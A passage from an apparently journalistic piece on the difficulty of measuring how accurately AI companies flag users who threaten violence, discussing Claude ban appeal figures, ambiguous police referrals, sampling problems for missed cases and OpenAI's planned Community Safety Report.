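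The share of bans that were mistaken could be very different from 11%, because there were only about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans, and people with a good case may be more likely to appeal. Overturned bans amount to 0.4% of all bans, but some wrongly banned users may never have appealed. The figures also cover every kind of violation, including using Claude from an unsupported region, so they don't measure how accurately Anthropic identifies threats of violence.

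Even complete figures on referrals would be hard to interpret. If the police visit someone and no attack follows, the report may have been a false alarm, or it may have prevented one. Investigators could look for evidence of preparation, such as a weapon or a written plan, but someone may have intended violence without leaving any.

Missed cases are even harder to count. In the example, the software fails to flag 100 people planning violence, who are among about 999 million unflagged users. A random sample of a million unflagged users would have about a one in ten chance of including even one of them. A more practical method would be to start with known attackers and check whether each had an account, whether the software flagged it and at which stage the company decided not to report it. This would still miss anyone who planned an attack but never carried it out.

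OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, with the first due in early 2027. It is supposed to explain how the company detects and responds to violence, and to include "relevant data". Rijo notes that OpenAI has not said which measures it will publish.
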